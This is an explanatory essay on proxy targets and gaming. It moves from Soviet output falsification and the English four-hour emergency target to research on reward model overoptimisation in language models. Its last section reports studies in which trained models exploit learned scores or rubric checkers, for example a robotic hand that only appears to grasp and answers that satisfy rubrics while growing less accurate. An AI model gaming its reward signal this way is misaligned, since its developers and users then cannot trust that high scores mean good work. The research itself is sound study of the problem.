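Nove argued in 1956 that Soviet managers had no reason to cheat more in one year than in another. If he was right, false reports inflated the figures for output but not for its growth. Suppose real output rises from 100 to 110 and managers add 5% in both years. They report 105 and then 115.5, which is still 10% growth. But if they add 10% in the second year, they report 121, and growth appears to be about 15%.

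Stephen Shenfield, a British specialist on Soviet statistics, proposed in 1983 that cheating rose and fell with the ambition of the plan. Harrison's model of a rational manager shows why it might. A manager has to report a planned quantity *π*, made up of real output *x* and invented output *λ*. Each extra ton of either is harder to add than the last, because production takes effort and a bigger lie needs more accomplices. If the cost of the next ton is *ax* for real output and *bλ* for invented output, the manager does best to make the two equal, which gives

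*λ* = *aπ* / (*a* + *b*).

A higher plan therefore brings more real output and more lies. But in this simple version the share of lies stays the same, so Nove's rule would still hold. If lying is four times as burdensome for the manager as producing (*a* = 1, *b* = 4), he invents 20 tons under a plan of 100 tons and 30 tons under a plan of 150, or 20% each time.

It fails when production reaches a limit. If the farm can produce at most 90 tons, it has to invent 60 tons to report meeting a plan of 150, so 40% of the report is false. A bad harvest has a similar effect, because it makes real output harder to produce while lying is no harder than before. Ryazan's pledge in 1959 was well beyond what the region could produce.

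The control commission's cases seem to support Shenfield. They peaked during the war, in 1952 and, most sharply, in 1960, at the height of Khrushchev's farm campaigns. But the counts depend on how often the party investigated as well as how often people lied. In 1946 and 1947 the courts sent managers to prison for long terms, and a few months later they had almost no cases left, probably not because managers had become honest. In 1949 prosecutors dropped charges against three managers at the Azovstal steelworks who had obtained nearly 130,000 roubles in illegal bonuses. The Ryazan scandal itself led Moscow to inspect other regions.

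Harrison accepts that he cannot cleanly distinguish more lying from more investigation in his data, but he concludes that cheating varied from year to year. He suggests that it spread by imitation, as managers who saw their neighbours lying felt safer doing the same. The CIA also believed that falsification had increased after 1958. It blamed impossible pledges and the abolition that year of the state's machine and tractor stations, which had given Moscow its own observers on the farms. But the CIA relied heavily on public confessions made after the party began to demand them, so its evidence has the same weakness.

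Ryazan provides a better test. Up to 48,000 of the 150,000 tons it reported in 1959, or 32%, were fictitious. If the same share of its 1958 figure had been false, real deliveries that year would have been about 33,000 tons, and the region's own production would have had to rise by more than 80% in twelve months to reach 60,000. That is hard to believe even with heavy slaughter, and it is much more likely that the false share rose with the pledge.

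Kirov, a farming region north-east of Moscow, shows that ambition was not the only cause of false reporting. Its leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was competing with Ryazan and bullied his officials at least as hard as Larionov did. Kirov delivered about 97,000 tons in 1959, including about 37,000 bought from local people. But inspectors found only 3,100 tons of cattle improperly held for fattening and fake receipts for less than 1,000 tons. Gorlizki attributes the difference to trust. Larionov had spent a decade promoting and protecting the same district secretaries, who were willing to take risks for him. Pcheliakov sacked his secretaries so often that few would lie for one another.

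When Kirov raised its pledge for 1960 to 130,000 tons and then to 180,000, it issued fake receipts for 895 tons in six months, nearly the maximum it could have issued in all of 1959. So lying seems to have increased there too, from a much lower base. Shenfield was probably right that official figures for Soviet farming in these years overstated growth as well as output. There is too little evidence to say whether the same was true of industry.

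### Why managers held back

Soviet planners usually based each year's target on the previous year's result. Economists call this the *ratchet*, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. A good year raised the target, which rarely came down again, so managers had a reason to produce less than they could.

Suppose a factory can make 1,100 tons a year and has a target of 1,000. Its manager gets 600 roubles for reaching the target and 30 more for each percentage point above it, and each year's output becomes the next year's target. If the factory makes all it can, the manager earns 900 roubles in the first year. The target then rises to 1,100 tons, so the manager earns 600 in each later year, for a five-year total of 3,300. A manager who beats the target by just 1% each year earns 630 a year, or 3,150 over the same period. Producing at full capacity therefore earns only 150 roubles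 more over five years, and once the target equals capacity, a single broken machine or late delivery would cost the manager 600.

The false reports suggest that managers thought this way. Harrison found 16 party cases that recorded the total a manager had claimed. The lowest was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%, even though managers earned more for exceeding the plan. In 1960 two Leningrad breweries sold each other similar quantities of malt, counted both sales as output, and just passed 100%. Managers probably kept their claims low because they feared a higher target. Fear of discovery could also explain the low claims, but a manager who had already invented a sixth of the plan would have run little extra risk by inventing slightly more.

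While some farms invented output, others concealed capacity. The CIA describes cotton growers who sowed more land than they reported, which made their yields look higher and earned them bonuses for above-plan deliveries. After the state abolished those bonuses in 1958, farms kept hidden fields as insurance against missing a target.

Larionov aimed far above the plan instead of holding back. This brought him national fame, which a result of 101% would not have done, and the higher target came only later. The ratchet also applied to his false results. Ryazan's inflated milk figures helped persuade Khrushchev to ask for three times the planned amount of meat, and the pledge of 150,000 tons led to one of 200,000.

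False results could also raise other regions' targets. In January 1960 Tula's party leader admitted his region had met only 73% of its meat pledge, although it had sold the state 32% more meat than in 1958. He said Tula had fallen seriously behind Ryazan and needed a higher pledge. The region later promised three annual plans' worth of meat.

The American economist Martin Weitzman analysed a possible remedy in 1976, drawing on recent Soviet reforms. The planner proposes a target and a bonus, and the manager may then choose a different target. Suppose the planner proposes 1,000 tons and 600 roubles. Each ton the manager adds to the target raises the bonus by 3 roubles. At the end of the year, each ton above the chosen target earns 2 roubles and each ton below it costs 4. A manager who expects to make 1,080 tons, and does, earns 840 roubles by choosing 1,080, but only 760 by choosing 1,000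 and 820 by choosing 1,100. The honest forecast earns the most because a ton adds more to the bonus if it is included in the target, but missing the target by a ton costs more than promising that ton added. If output is uncertain, the best choice at these rates is the figure the factory has an even chance of reaching. The scheme works within a single year, but if the planner bases next year's proposal on this year's output, the manager still has a reason to hold back. It also doesn't prevent false reporting, since a manager who promises 1,080 tons and makes 1,000 can collect the full bonus by inventing the other 80.

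## The four-hour emergency department target in England

In the early 2000s the British government began to run the English health service through published targets, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan, a professor of management science, and Christopher Hood, a professor of government, called this "targets and terror" and considered it a milder version of the Soviet system. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), they found gaming and false reporting like that of Soviet managers. But one target, a four-hour limit on the time patients spent in emergency departments, probably also saved lives.

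### The rule and its penalties

The government announced the four-hour limit in 2000. From December 2004, hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The four hours included treatment as well as waiting, so a patient who saw a doctor after ten minutes could still exceed the limit if a blood test came back late. The government lowered the required share to 95% in November 2010.

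The penalties for missing the target changed more often than the target itself. From 2001 the Department of Health published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, the type of public body that runs hospitals and ambulance services. Bevan and Hood described this as naming and shaming in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). The ratings ended in 2005, and fines came later. According to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), which gives all sums in dollars, a hospital that missed the 95% mark in any week in 2011–12 paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours. The average payment for treating an emergency patient was $140.

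A hospital with 2,000 emergency patients a week could therefore keep 100 of them past four hours and owe nothing, but with one more it would owe $30,300. This resembles the Soviet bonus for reaching 100% of the plan. However, managers told the three economists that they aimed every day for the highest possible share of patients within four hours. Hospitals installed software that tracked each patient, and in some departments a patient's name changed colour on the screen after three hours.

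### Official times and patients' own accounts

In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were coming. Bevan and Hood took these official figures from the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

Patients reported longer stays than the official figures showed. In a survey for 2002–03, only 69% said they had spent less than four hours in the department, although 139 of the 158 hospital trusts officially reached 90%. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. People misremember how long they waited, but the difference is too large to ignore. The eight-point rise in the survey figure also suggests that some of the improvement was real, since patients had no target to meet.

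Waiting times for planned hospital treatment have been compared between England and the rest of the United Kingdom, but there is no similar comparison for emergency departments. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned treatment, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. The policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, saw "no doubt" that the English approach had worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

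### How hospitals stopped the clock

Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring their performance. Emergency patients got faster care during that period, but the results were a poor guide to the rest of the year.

Other hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident they could deal with them within four hours. This started the clock later without shortening anybody's wait. It also kept the ambulances from answering other calls, and Bevan and Hood cite a case in which somebody died. A separate target required hospitals to find each admitted emergency patient a bed within 12 hours. Some responded by moving trolleys into hallways and counting them as beds, which is closer to false reporting than to gaming.

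A target for first appointments caused worse harm at one hospital's eye clinic. Staff met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Nobody knows how common these practices were, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers may have preferred not to investigate, much as Soviet supervisors tolerated gaming because they, like the managers, wanted good results. The studies Bevan and Hood cite found manipulation at between 7% and 33% of the organisations examined, but covered several different targets.

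### Ambulances and the eighth minute

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services reached only 40% in that time. It began to count heavily towards star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes. Response times normally tail off gradually, with somewhat fewer ambulances arriving in the ninth minute than in the eighth. The altered records instead spike at eight minutes and then drop suddenly, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes.

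Economists call this kind of pile-up on the favourable side of a threshold *bunching*. It is useful for detecting gaming because investigators don't need an independent measure of the goal, only a reasonable estimate of what the figures would look like without the threshold. But bunching shows only that people responded to the threshold, and they may have done so honestly. An ambulance crew in traffic can hardly time its arrival to within a few seconds, so a sharp spike in arrivals just inside the target probably means that somebody changed the records. Hospital staff, however, can choose when to send a patient home or to a ward, so if departures spike just before four hours, the recorded times may be accurate.

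Ambulance services could also meet their eight-minute response target without altering recorded times. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. Critics alleged that some services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where patients are easier to reach in time. That would help more people but leave rural patients waiting longer.

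### Using the spike to measure the effect

The four-hour target applied to every English hospital at once, so researchers had no hospitals without the target to use as a comparison. They also couldn't compare times before and after it began, because nobody had systematically collected the earlier data. Gruber and colleagues instead used the spike in departures at four hours. They had records of 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, and the dates of any patient deaths.

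They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts before three hours and after six hours and forty minutes, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left in each interval in between without the target. They chose the upper cut-off so that the surplus of departures just before four hours matched the shortage afterwards, as it should if the target changed only the timing of departures.

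The difference between the curve and the actual departures gives the time saved. The target shortened the average visit by 7 minutes across all patients, and by 21 minutes for those whose visits fell within the affected range. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target saved an average of 59 minutes.

Estimating the effect on admissions and deaths is harder. Patients with long visits tend to be sicker, so if the target makes some of them leave earlier, the group leaving just before four hours becomes sicker on average. Admissions and deaths in that group would rise even if doctors treated everyone as before. The economists had to subtract the effect of this change in the mix of patients.

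Suppose 1,000 patients leave a department in the fourth hour. Of these, 800 would have left then anyway, and 2.5% of patients like them die within a month, or 20 people. The other 200 would have stayed longer, and 5% of patients like them die, or 10 people. If the target changed only the time of departure, there should be 30 deaths. If there are 26, the target has prevented four, a fall of 13%. The real estimates, for patients who left in the fourth hour, were these:

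| Outcome | Effect of the target | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to a ward | +4.6 percentage points | +12% |
| Tests per patient | +0.1 | +5% |
| Inpatient costs over 30 days | +$126 | +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |

Gruber and colleagues published the final version in 2023, with the same estimates for time saved and deaths.

Doctors admitted some patients to meet the four-hour target. Admissions rose, but inpatient procedures and time spent in hospital did not rise measurably, so many of the extra admissions seem to have been in name only. The government still paid the hospitals for them. If the benefit lasted exactly a year and there were no later costs, each year of life saved cost about $43,000. This is slightly above the British benchmark, which the economists put at $28,000 to $42,000, and far below a common American benchmark of $100,000.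 The real cost may have been lower, because the government paid standard rates for patients who often needed little care.

Altered records could also produce a spike. The economists checked the last digit of each recorded time, since staff who invent times often favour certain digits, and concluded that less than 1% of records were probably false. This check would miss anyone who varied the digits. A better reason to believe the records is that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. If changing times had been easy, those hospitals could have avoided the fines.

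### How much credit the target deserves

Hospital staff disagreed about the target. One nurse recalled that before the target, patients on trolleys at eight in the evening were sometimes still there the next morning. A medical student complained that managers appeared when a patient's stay approached three and a half hours and cared only that the patient left. Both could be right, since the study found that doctors changed their decisions because of the time limit and that fewer patients died.

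If staff had hurried healthier patients to meet the four-hour target, the lower death rate would reflect that choice rather than any benefit from speed. The economists found no difference in age or in the share arriving by ambulance between the patients staff hurried and those who stayed late. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose, because a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit at any moment and about as many doctors on duty.

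The economists found no evidence that staff saved time for slow cases by neglecting patients likely to leave within three hours. When many patients were close to four hours, new arrivals likely to need more than three hours did wait longer. These waits fell largely on the group the economists were already studying, and their estimates took the delays into account.

The reason fewer patients died is less certain. The target made visits shorter and admissions more common, and either could have reduced deaths. Visit times and deaths fell most among patients with the most dangerous conditions, but admissions rose no more for them than for others. When wards were crowded, the target produced fewer extra admissions but prevented about as many deaths. Both patterns suggest that shorter visits, rather than extra admissions, reduced deaths. The economists acknowledged in a VoxEU article that this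 part of their evidence was "not causal".

The size of the effect is a reason for caution. The 14% is an average for everyone who left in the fourth hour, including people who would have left then anyway. In the example above, if only the 200 patients who left early benefited, leaving about an hour sooner cut their deaths from ten to six, or 40%. That is a lot to expect from an hour, even though most of the reduction was in conditions known to need fast treatment. The effect faded to about 3% after a year, which suggests some of the deaths were only postponed.

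The study also leaves out some possible harm. The clock started when patients entered the department, so the data would not show what happened to someone waiting in an ambulance outside, or to someone at home whose ambulance was stuck in that queue. The economists did not estimate the effect on patients already on the wards that received the extra admissions. Because their method holds staffing and technology fixed, it measures what the four-hour threshold did in 2011–13, not the full effect of introducing the target in 2004. Even so, the evidence is much better than for most targets, and it suggests that this one reduced deaths among emergency patients while distorting some medical decisions.

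### Why hours worked better than tons

The time patients spent in an emergency department was part of the goal as well as a proxy for good care. A shorter stay is usually good for the patient, whatever the hospital's reason for providing it. Patients dislike waiting, their condition may get worse, and they take up space that the next person could use. A steel mill, by contrast, could meet its target by making sheet thicker than its customers wanted, and the extra steel was useless to them.

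The easiest way to comply also helped limit the harm. When only a few patients were close to the limit, a doctor could often meet the target by deciding sooner or ordering another test instead of watching and waiting. Admitting someone unnecessarily cost money, but it put them in a bed with nurses nearby. Keeping patients outside in ambulances was much worse, but everyone could see the queue. Unlike Soviet mill managers, who never met the people who had to use their steel, doctors saw their patients and had their own reasons not to send a sick one home just to meet a target.

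The target also allowed hospitals to keep 5% of patients longer than four hours without penalty, so a doctor who thought a patient needed five hours in the department could keep them there without making the hospital miss the target. A one-hour limit would have made time a much worse proxy, because many patients cannot be safely assessed that quickly.

### The target in 2026

The 95% standard is still in force, but England last met it over a full year in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E*, published in September 2026, reports that 95.7% of patients left within four hours in 2013–14, 70.8% in 2022–23 and 74.9% in 2025–26. Since 2023 NHS England, which runs the health service, has set lower interim targets, most recently 85% by 2028–29.

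The interim target for March 2026 was 78%. According to NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, hospitals reached 72.5% in January, 74.1% in February and 77.1% in March. NHS Providers reported 76.9% for April, so the improvement did not disappear after the deadline, as it might have if hospitals had made only the kind of temporary effort they made in the early 2000s.

The national figure makes major hospitals look better than they are, because it includes centres that treat minor injuries. In April, major and single-specialty departments dealt with only 64.4% of their patients within four hours. Suppose a hospital deals with 600 of its 1,000 emergency patients in time. If its trust opens a walk-in centre that treats another 500 people, all within four hours, the trust's combined result rises from 60% to 73%, even though waits in the main department haven't changed. This example doesn't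 show that any trust opened a centre to improve its figures, and a walk-in centre may be worth having for other reasons.

According to NHS England's *Statistical commentary June 2026* (2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation accredited the national figures in July 2025. Accreditation is reassuring about how officials compile the figures, but it is not an audit of the times each hospital enters. The National Audit Office found too little national measurement of whether patients get the right treatment at the right time after admission. A hospital could therefore still use a placeholder admission to improve the four-hour figure while the patient waited for care on a ward.

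The target also gives hospitals no incentive to hurry once a patient has stayed four hours, because keeping them for another eight makes no difference to the figure. A manager who cared only about the target would attend to a patient at three hours and fifty minutes before one at eleven hours. This weakness matters more now because a quarter of patients stay longer than four hours, compared with about 5% in the past.

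The National Audit Office reported in a press release, *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, that the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more had tripled since before the pandemic. In a Royal College of Emergency Medicine statement, *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*, Church (2026) said that more than 170,000 patients waited that long in October 2026. Office for National Statistics analysis suggests that these patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving as people who wait two hours. Some of that difference may reflect how ill they were when they arrived.

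The four-hour target is probably not the main cause of these waits. The National Audit Office points to full wards and to patients who are well enough to leave hospital but cannot, often because nobody has arranged their medicine or a place in a care home. In May 2026 an average of 2,241 patients were waiting in emergency department corridors in any 24-hour period. Deciding sooner that a patient needs a bed does not free one, so pressure on emergency departments alone can no longer achieve what it did when hospitals had more room.

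## Language models trained against a learned score

Researchers can train a language model, the program that writes a chatbot's replies, to produce answers that get a high score from a second program. The score is a proxy for the goal, which is answers that people would judge to be good. Researchers can raise the pressure on the proxy a little at a time and measure a stand-in for the goal at every step. Nobody could have done this with England's four-hour target, running it at twenty different strengths and counting the deaths at each one.

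### How human choices become a score

To improve a language model's answers, developers can show people a question with two answers and ask which they prefer. Asking about every answer the model writes during training would take far too long, so developers use the choices already collected to train a *reward model*. This neural network takes a question and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer.

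Developers usually connect scores to choices with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the network gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

If two answers have equal scores, the person is predicted to be equally likely to choose either one. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the person chooses the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. If the first answer leads by a point but the person chose the second, training adjusts the network to lower the first answer's score a little and raise the second's. After many thousands of comparisons, the network predicts people's choices fairly well for answers like the ones it has seen.

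The simplest way to use a reward model is *best of n*. The language model writes *n* answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This leaves the language model unchanged, and the pressure depends on *n*. In *reinforcement learning*, the language model also writes answers and the reward model scores them, but the training program then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Here the pressure grows with the amount of training.

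Researchers measure how far either method has moved the answers with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. If the starting model gives an answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), and the new system gives it with probability *q*(*y*), then

KL = Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)],

where the sum covers every possible answer. KL is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. Shifting the split to 60–40 gives a KL of 0.020, and shifting it twice as far, to 70–30, gives 0.082, about four times as much. Because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, its square root, *d*, behaves more like an ordinary distance. For best of *n*, KL is simply log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

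### The rise and fall of the gold score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton set out to measure how optimising harder for a proxy affects the true goal. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold model" had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained each of a series of smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's choices. Then they pushed a language model towards high proxy scores by each method and recorded how the gold model's score changed.

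The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With the starting model's average set at zero, the gold score *R* closely followed these curves:

- best of *n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constant *α* determines the early gains, and *β* determines the losses that build up with distance. Both values come from fitting the curves to the data, and they differ between the two methods.

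The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best of *n* the slope is *α* − 2*βd*, so the peak is at *d* = *α*/2*β*, where the gold score equals *α*²/4*β*. At twice that distance the gold score is back to zero, and picking the top-scoring answer is no better than taking the first one the model writes. For reinforcement learning the slope is *α* − *β* − *β* log *d*, so the peak is at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1), where the gold score is *β* times that distance. The gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

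With invented constants of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, best of *n* would give these results:

| Answers to choose from | KL | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing from ten answers gives most of the possible gain. Past 148, the chosen answer gets worse, but slowly, and even the one chosen from 60,000 is much better than a single answer. A developer using this proxy would lose little by stopping somewhat too early or too late.

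Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. The formula still held when they tried up to 60,000, a much harder test than fitting a curve to existing data. The formula for reinforcement learning is flawed at very short distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, *α* hardly changed with the proxy's size, but *β* shrank. If *α* is 1, cutting *β* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the gold score there from 1.4 to 1.8. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, whereas adding new comparisons to reach four times as many helped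 substantially.

The size of the language model mattered less. The larger of the two models tested improved less because it started with better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The experiment makes it possible to distinguish two stages that were hard to tell apart in Soviet factories or English hospitals. Before the peak, the gap between proxy and goal is already growing, but performance on the goal still improves. After the peak, performance on the goal gets worse, which is called *overoptimisation*. The proxy score rises in both stages, so a developer who sees only that score cannot tell which stage the model is in.

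Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal effects. As the pressure rises, the answers become less like those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Ordinary random error could not explain the fall, because in the simplest model, with bell-curve errors, a higher proxy score always goes with a higher expected gold score.

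### The gold score was also a proxy

One question in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a single try, the language model gave a rambling answer about clams. When a small proxy picked the best of ten answers, it chose "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored 0.90 with the proxy but −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.95 with the proxy and 0.55 with the gold model.

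Results for one question are noisy, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. But the gold model preferred the pothole to the sponge, and few people would agree. The study measured how far a small model's score departs from that of the large gold model. Both were built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, so they may share some mistakes. An answer that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, so human readers could notice the answers getting worse before the gold score falls.

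Human choices are also an imperfect guide to the goal. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their curves don't include this kind of error, because their experiment defined the gold model's choices as correct.

### When more pressure does no harm

An imperfect proxy does not have to produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error, like the three pointless calls that every helpline agent added, does not change the ranking, so choosing from more answers can only help.

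Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions the average true score for best of *n* can change direction at most once as *n* grows. It may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their abstract calls the rise and fall "inevitable", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The shape depends on how the proxy's errors relate to its high scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed mathematically that the frequency of very large errors also matters.

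Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, counted how often pursuing a proxy harder made an agent do worse on the true goal in small simulated worlds. Some worlds were grids that the agent crossed from one corner to the other, sometimes beside a cliff, and others were branching trees or random networks of situations and actions. For each world, the researchers drew a random reward as the goal, then made ten proxies by mixing it with a second random reward in different proportions. They varied how strongly the agent pursued the proxy, from almost random behaviour to single-minded pursuit.

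Across 30,400 data points, performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the others it ended at its highest level. The percentage depends on the worlds and proxies sampled, so it isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice. But the result does show that a mismatch between two sets of numbers is enough to cause the problem, even without a language model or a second party with its own aims.

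### Following a wall

Karwowski and colleagues also explained the fall geometrically. They described each behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours fill a solid shape with flat sides. The goal and the proxy both rise steadily across this shape, but in different directions.

Suppose someone is walking in a walled field where the goal improves towards the north and the proxy towards the north-east. Walking north-east improves both until the walker reaches a wall. The walker can still raise the proxy by following the wall in whichever direction leads partly north-east. If the wall runs east and slightly south, every further step raises the proxy and lowers the goal.

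The goal is less likely to fall if its direction is close to the proxy's. The risk grows as the walk continues, because each new wall turns the walker further from the original direction.

This led the researchers to a rule for early stopping. A developer may not know the goal's direction but may know that it lies within some angle *θ* of the proxy's. A step at an angle *φ* to the proxy's direction is then at an angle of at most *φ* + *θ* to the goal's, and it can lower the goal only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees. The rule is to stop when it does. The developer can detect this from the proxy alone, because the sum exceeds 90 degrees when the proxy's gain per step drops below sin *θ* times its gain in the best direction.

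In the field, *θ* is 45 degrees, and the rule correctly stops a walker who would have to follow a wall slightly south of east. It also stops a walker whose wall runs slightly west of north, even though that wall leads almost straight to the goal. The rule stops both because the walker doesn't know which side of the proxy the goal is on. In the simulated worlds, the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It also needs a reliable upper limit on *θ*, and a developer who sets that limit too low loses the guarantee.

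### Newer models and newer judges

Some newer training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs that people chose between. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too. The researchers used GPT-4, a stronger language model, to judge the answers. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these judgements well, but a quadratic curve in *d*, like the one for best of *n*, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall in answer quality is therefore better established than its exact formula. The problem remained after the researchers corrected for the length of answers, so length does not fully explain it.

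Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL the developer allows. Raising *K* helps until it reaches about log *M*. Beyond that, the data no longer contain enough information to tell the developer which answers are better. Log *M* grows very slowly, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

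They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxy, plain log *M* fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. These tests chose among or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model, so they are a better guide to best of *n* than to reinforcement learning.

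A more accurate proxy is not always a better one to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested language models as judges that picked the better of two stories. Some judges answered straight away, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model about stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training against the judges that answered straight away produced the better writer, according to the same gold model. Even among reasoning judges, one that was 79.2% accurate did better than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. Accuracy on human-written stories is therefore only a proxy for how well a judge works in training.

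The comparison between the two kinds of judge is uncertain because the gold model also gave its verdicts straight away, so it may have had the same preferences as the judges that did the same. When the researchers used a different judge, it preferred the writers trained by those judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the writer's best-rated stage began with the same line, which few human readers would enjoy. The evidence is firmer that larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the model they were training.

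*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method now common for questions with no single right answer. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and a language model checks which of them the answer includes. The researchers trained one model with a weak checker and another with a strong one, and compared the checkers' verdicts with those of three leading models.

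With the weak checker, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Of the medical criteria that the checker newly credited the model with meeting, the panel unanimously rejected 39% at first and 65% later. A typical mistake by the checker was to accept an answer that did only one of two things a criterion required. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at training step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong checker, HealthBench scores were still rising at the end of training, although the panel continued to reject 15% to 21% of the newly credited medical criteria.

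The strong checker did not fix flaws in the rubrics. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without them preferred the original model's. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Similarly, a more careful inspector would not have made Soviet factories produce the frying pans they neglected because the plan left them out.

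### How developers limit the effect

Developers commonly use a *KL penalty*, which subtracts points from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked like stopping training early. The model moved less, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Too strong a penalty can also keep the model from moving far enough to improve. When Raychev and colleagues loosened a similar constraint, their model's best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, on a scale like the one used for chess players.

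Another remedy is to collect new human choices as the answers change and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if their curve starts afresh each time. Splitting a distance *d* into *k* equal rounds gives

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d* + *β* log *k*),

which is *βd* log *k* more than a single round. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. They had not tested this, and the formula must fail for very large *k*, since otherwise the gain would have no limit. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern, in which retraining slows overoptimisation but each further round helps less.

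Other methods make the proxy harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists several, including scoring answers with a group of reward models instead of one, and proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the criteria during training so that the model has no fixed list to exploit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. In its experiments, the performance of ordinary best of *n* rose and then fell as *n* grew, while the cautious version kept improving. However, this method can also penalise good answers that are unusual.

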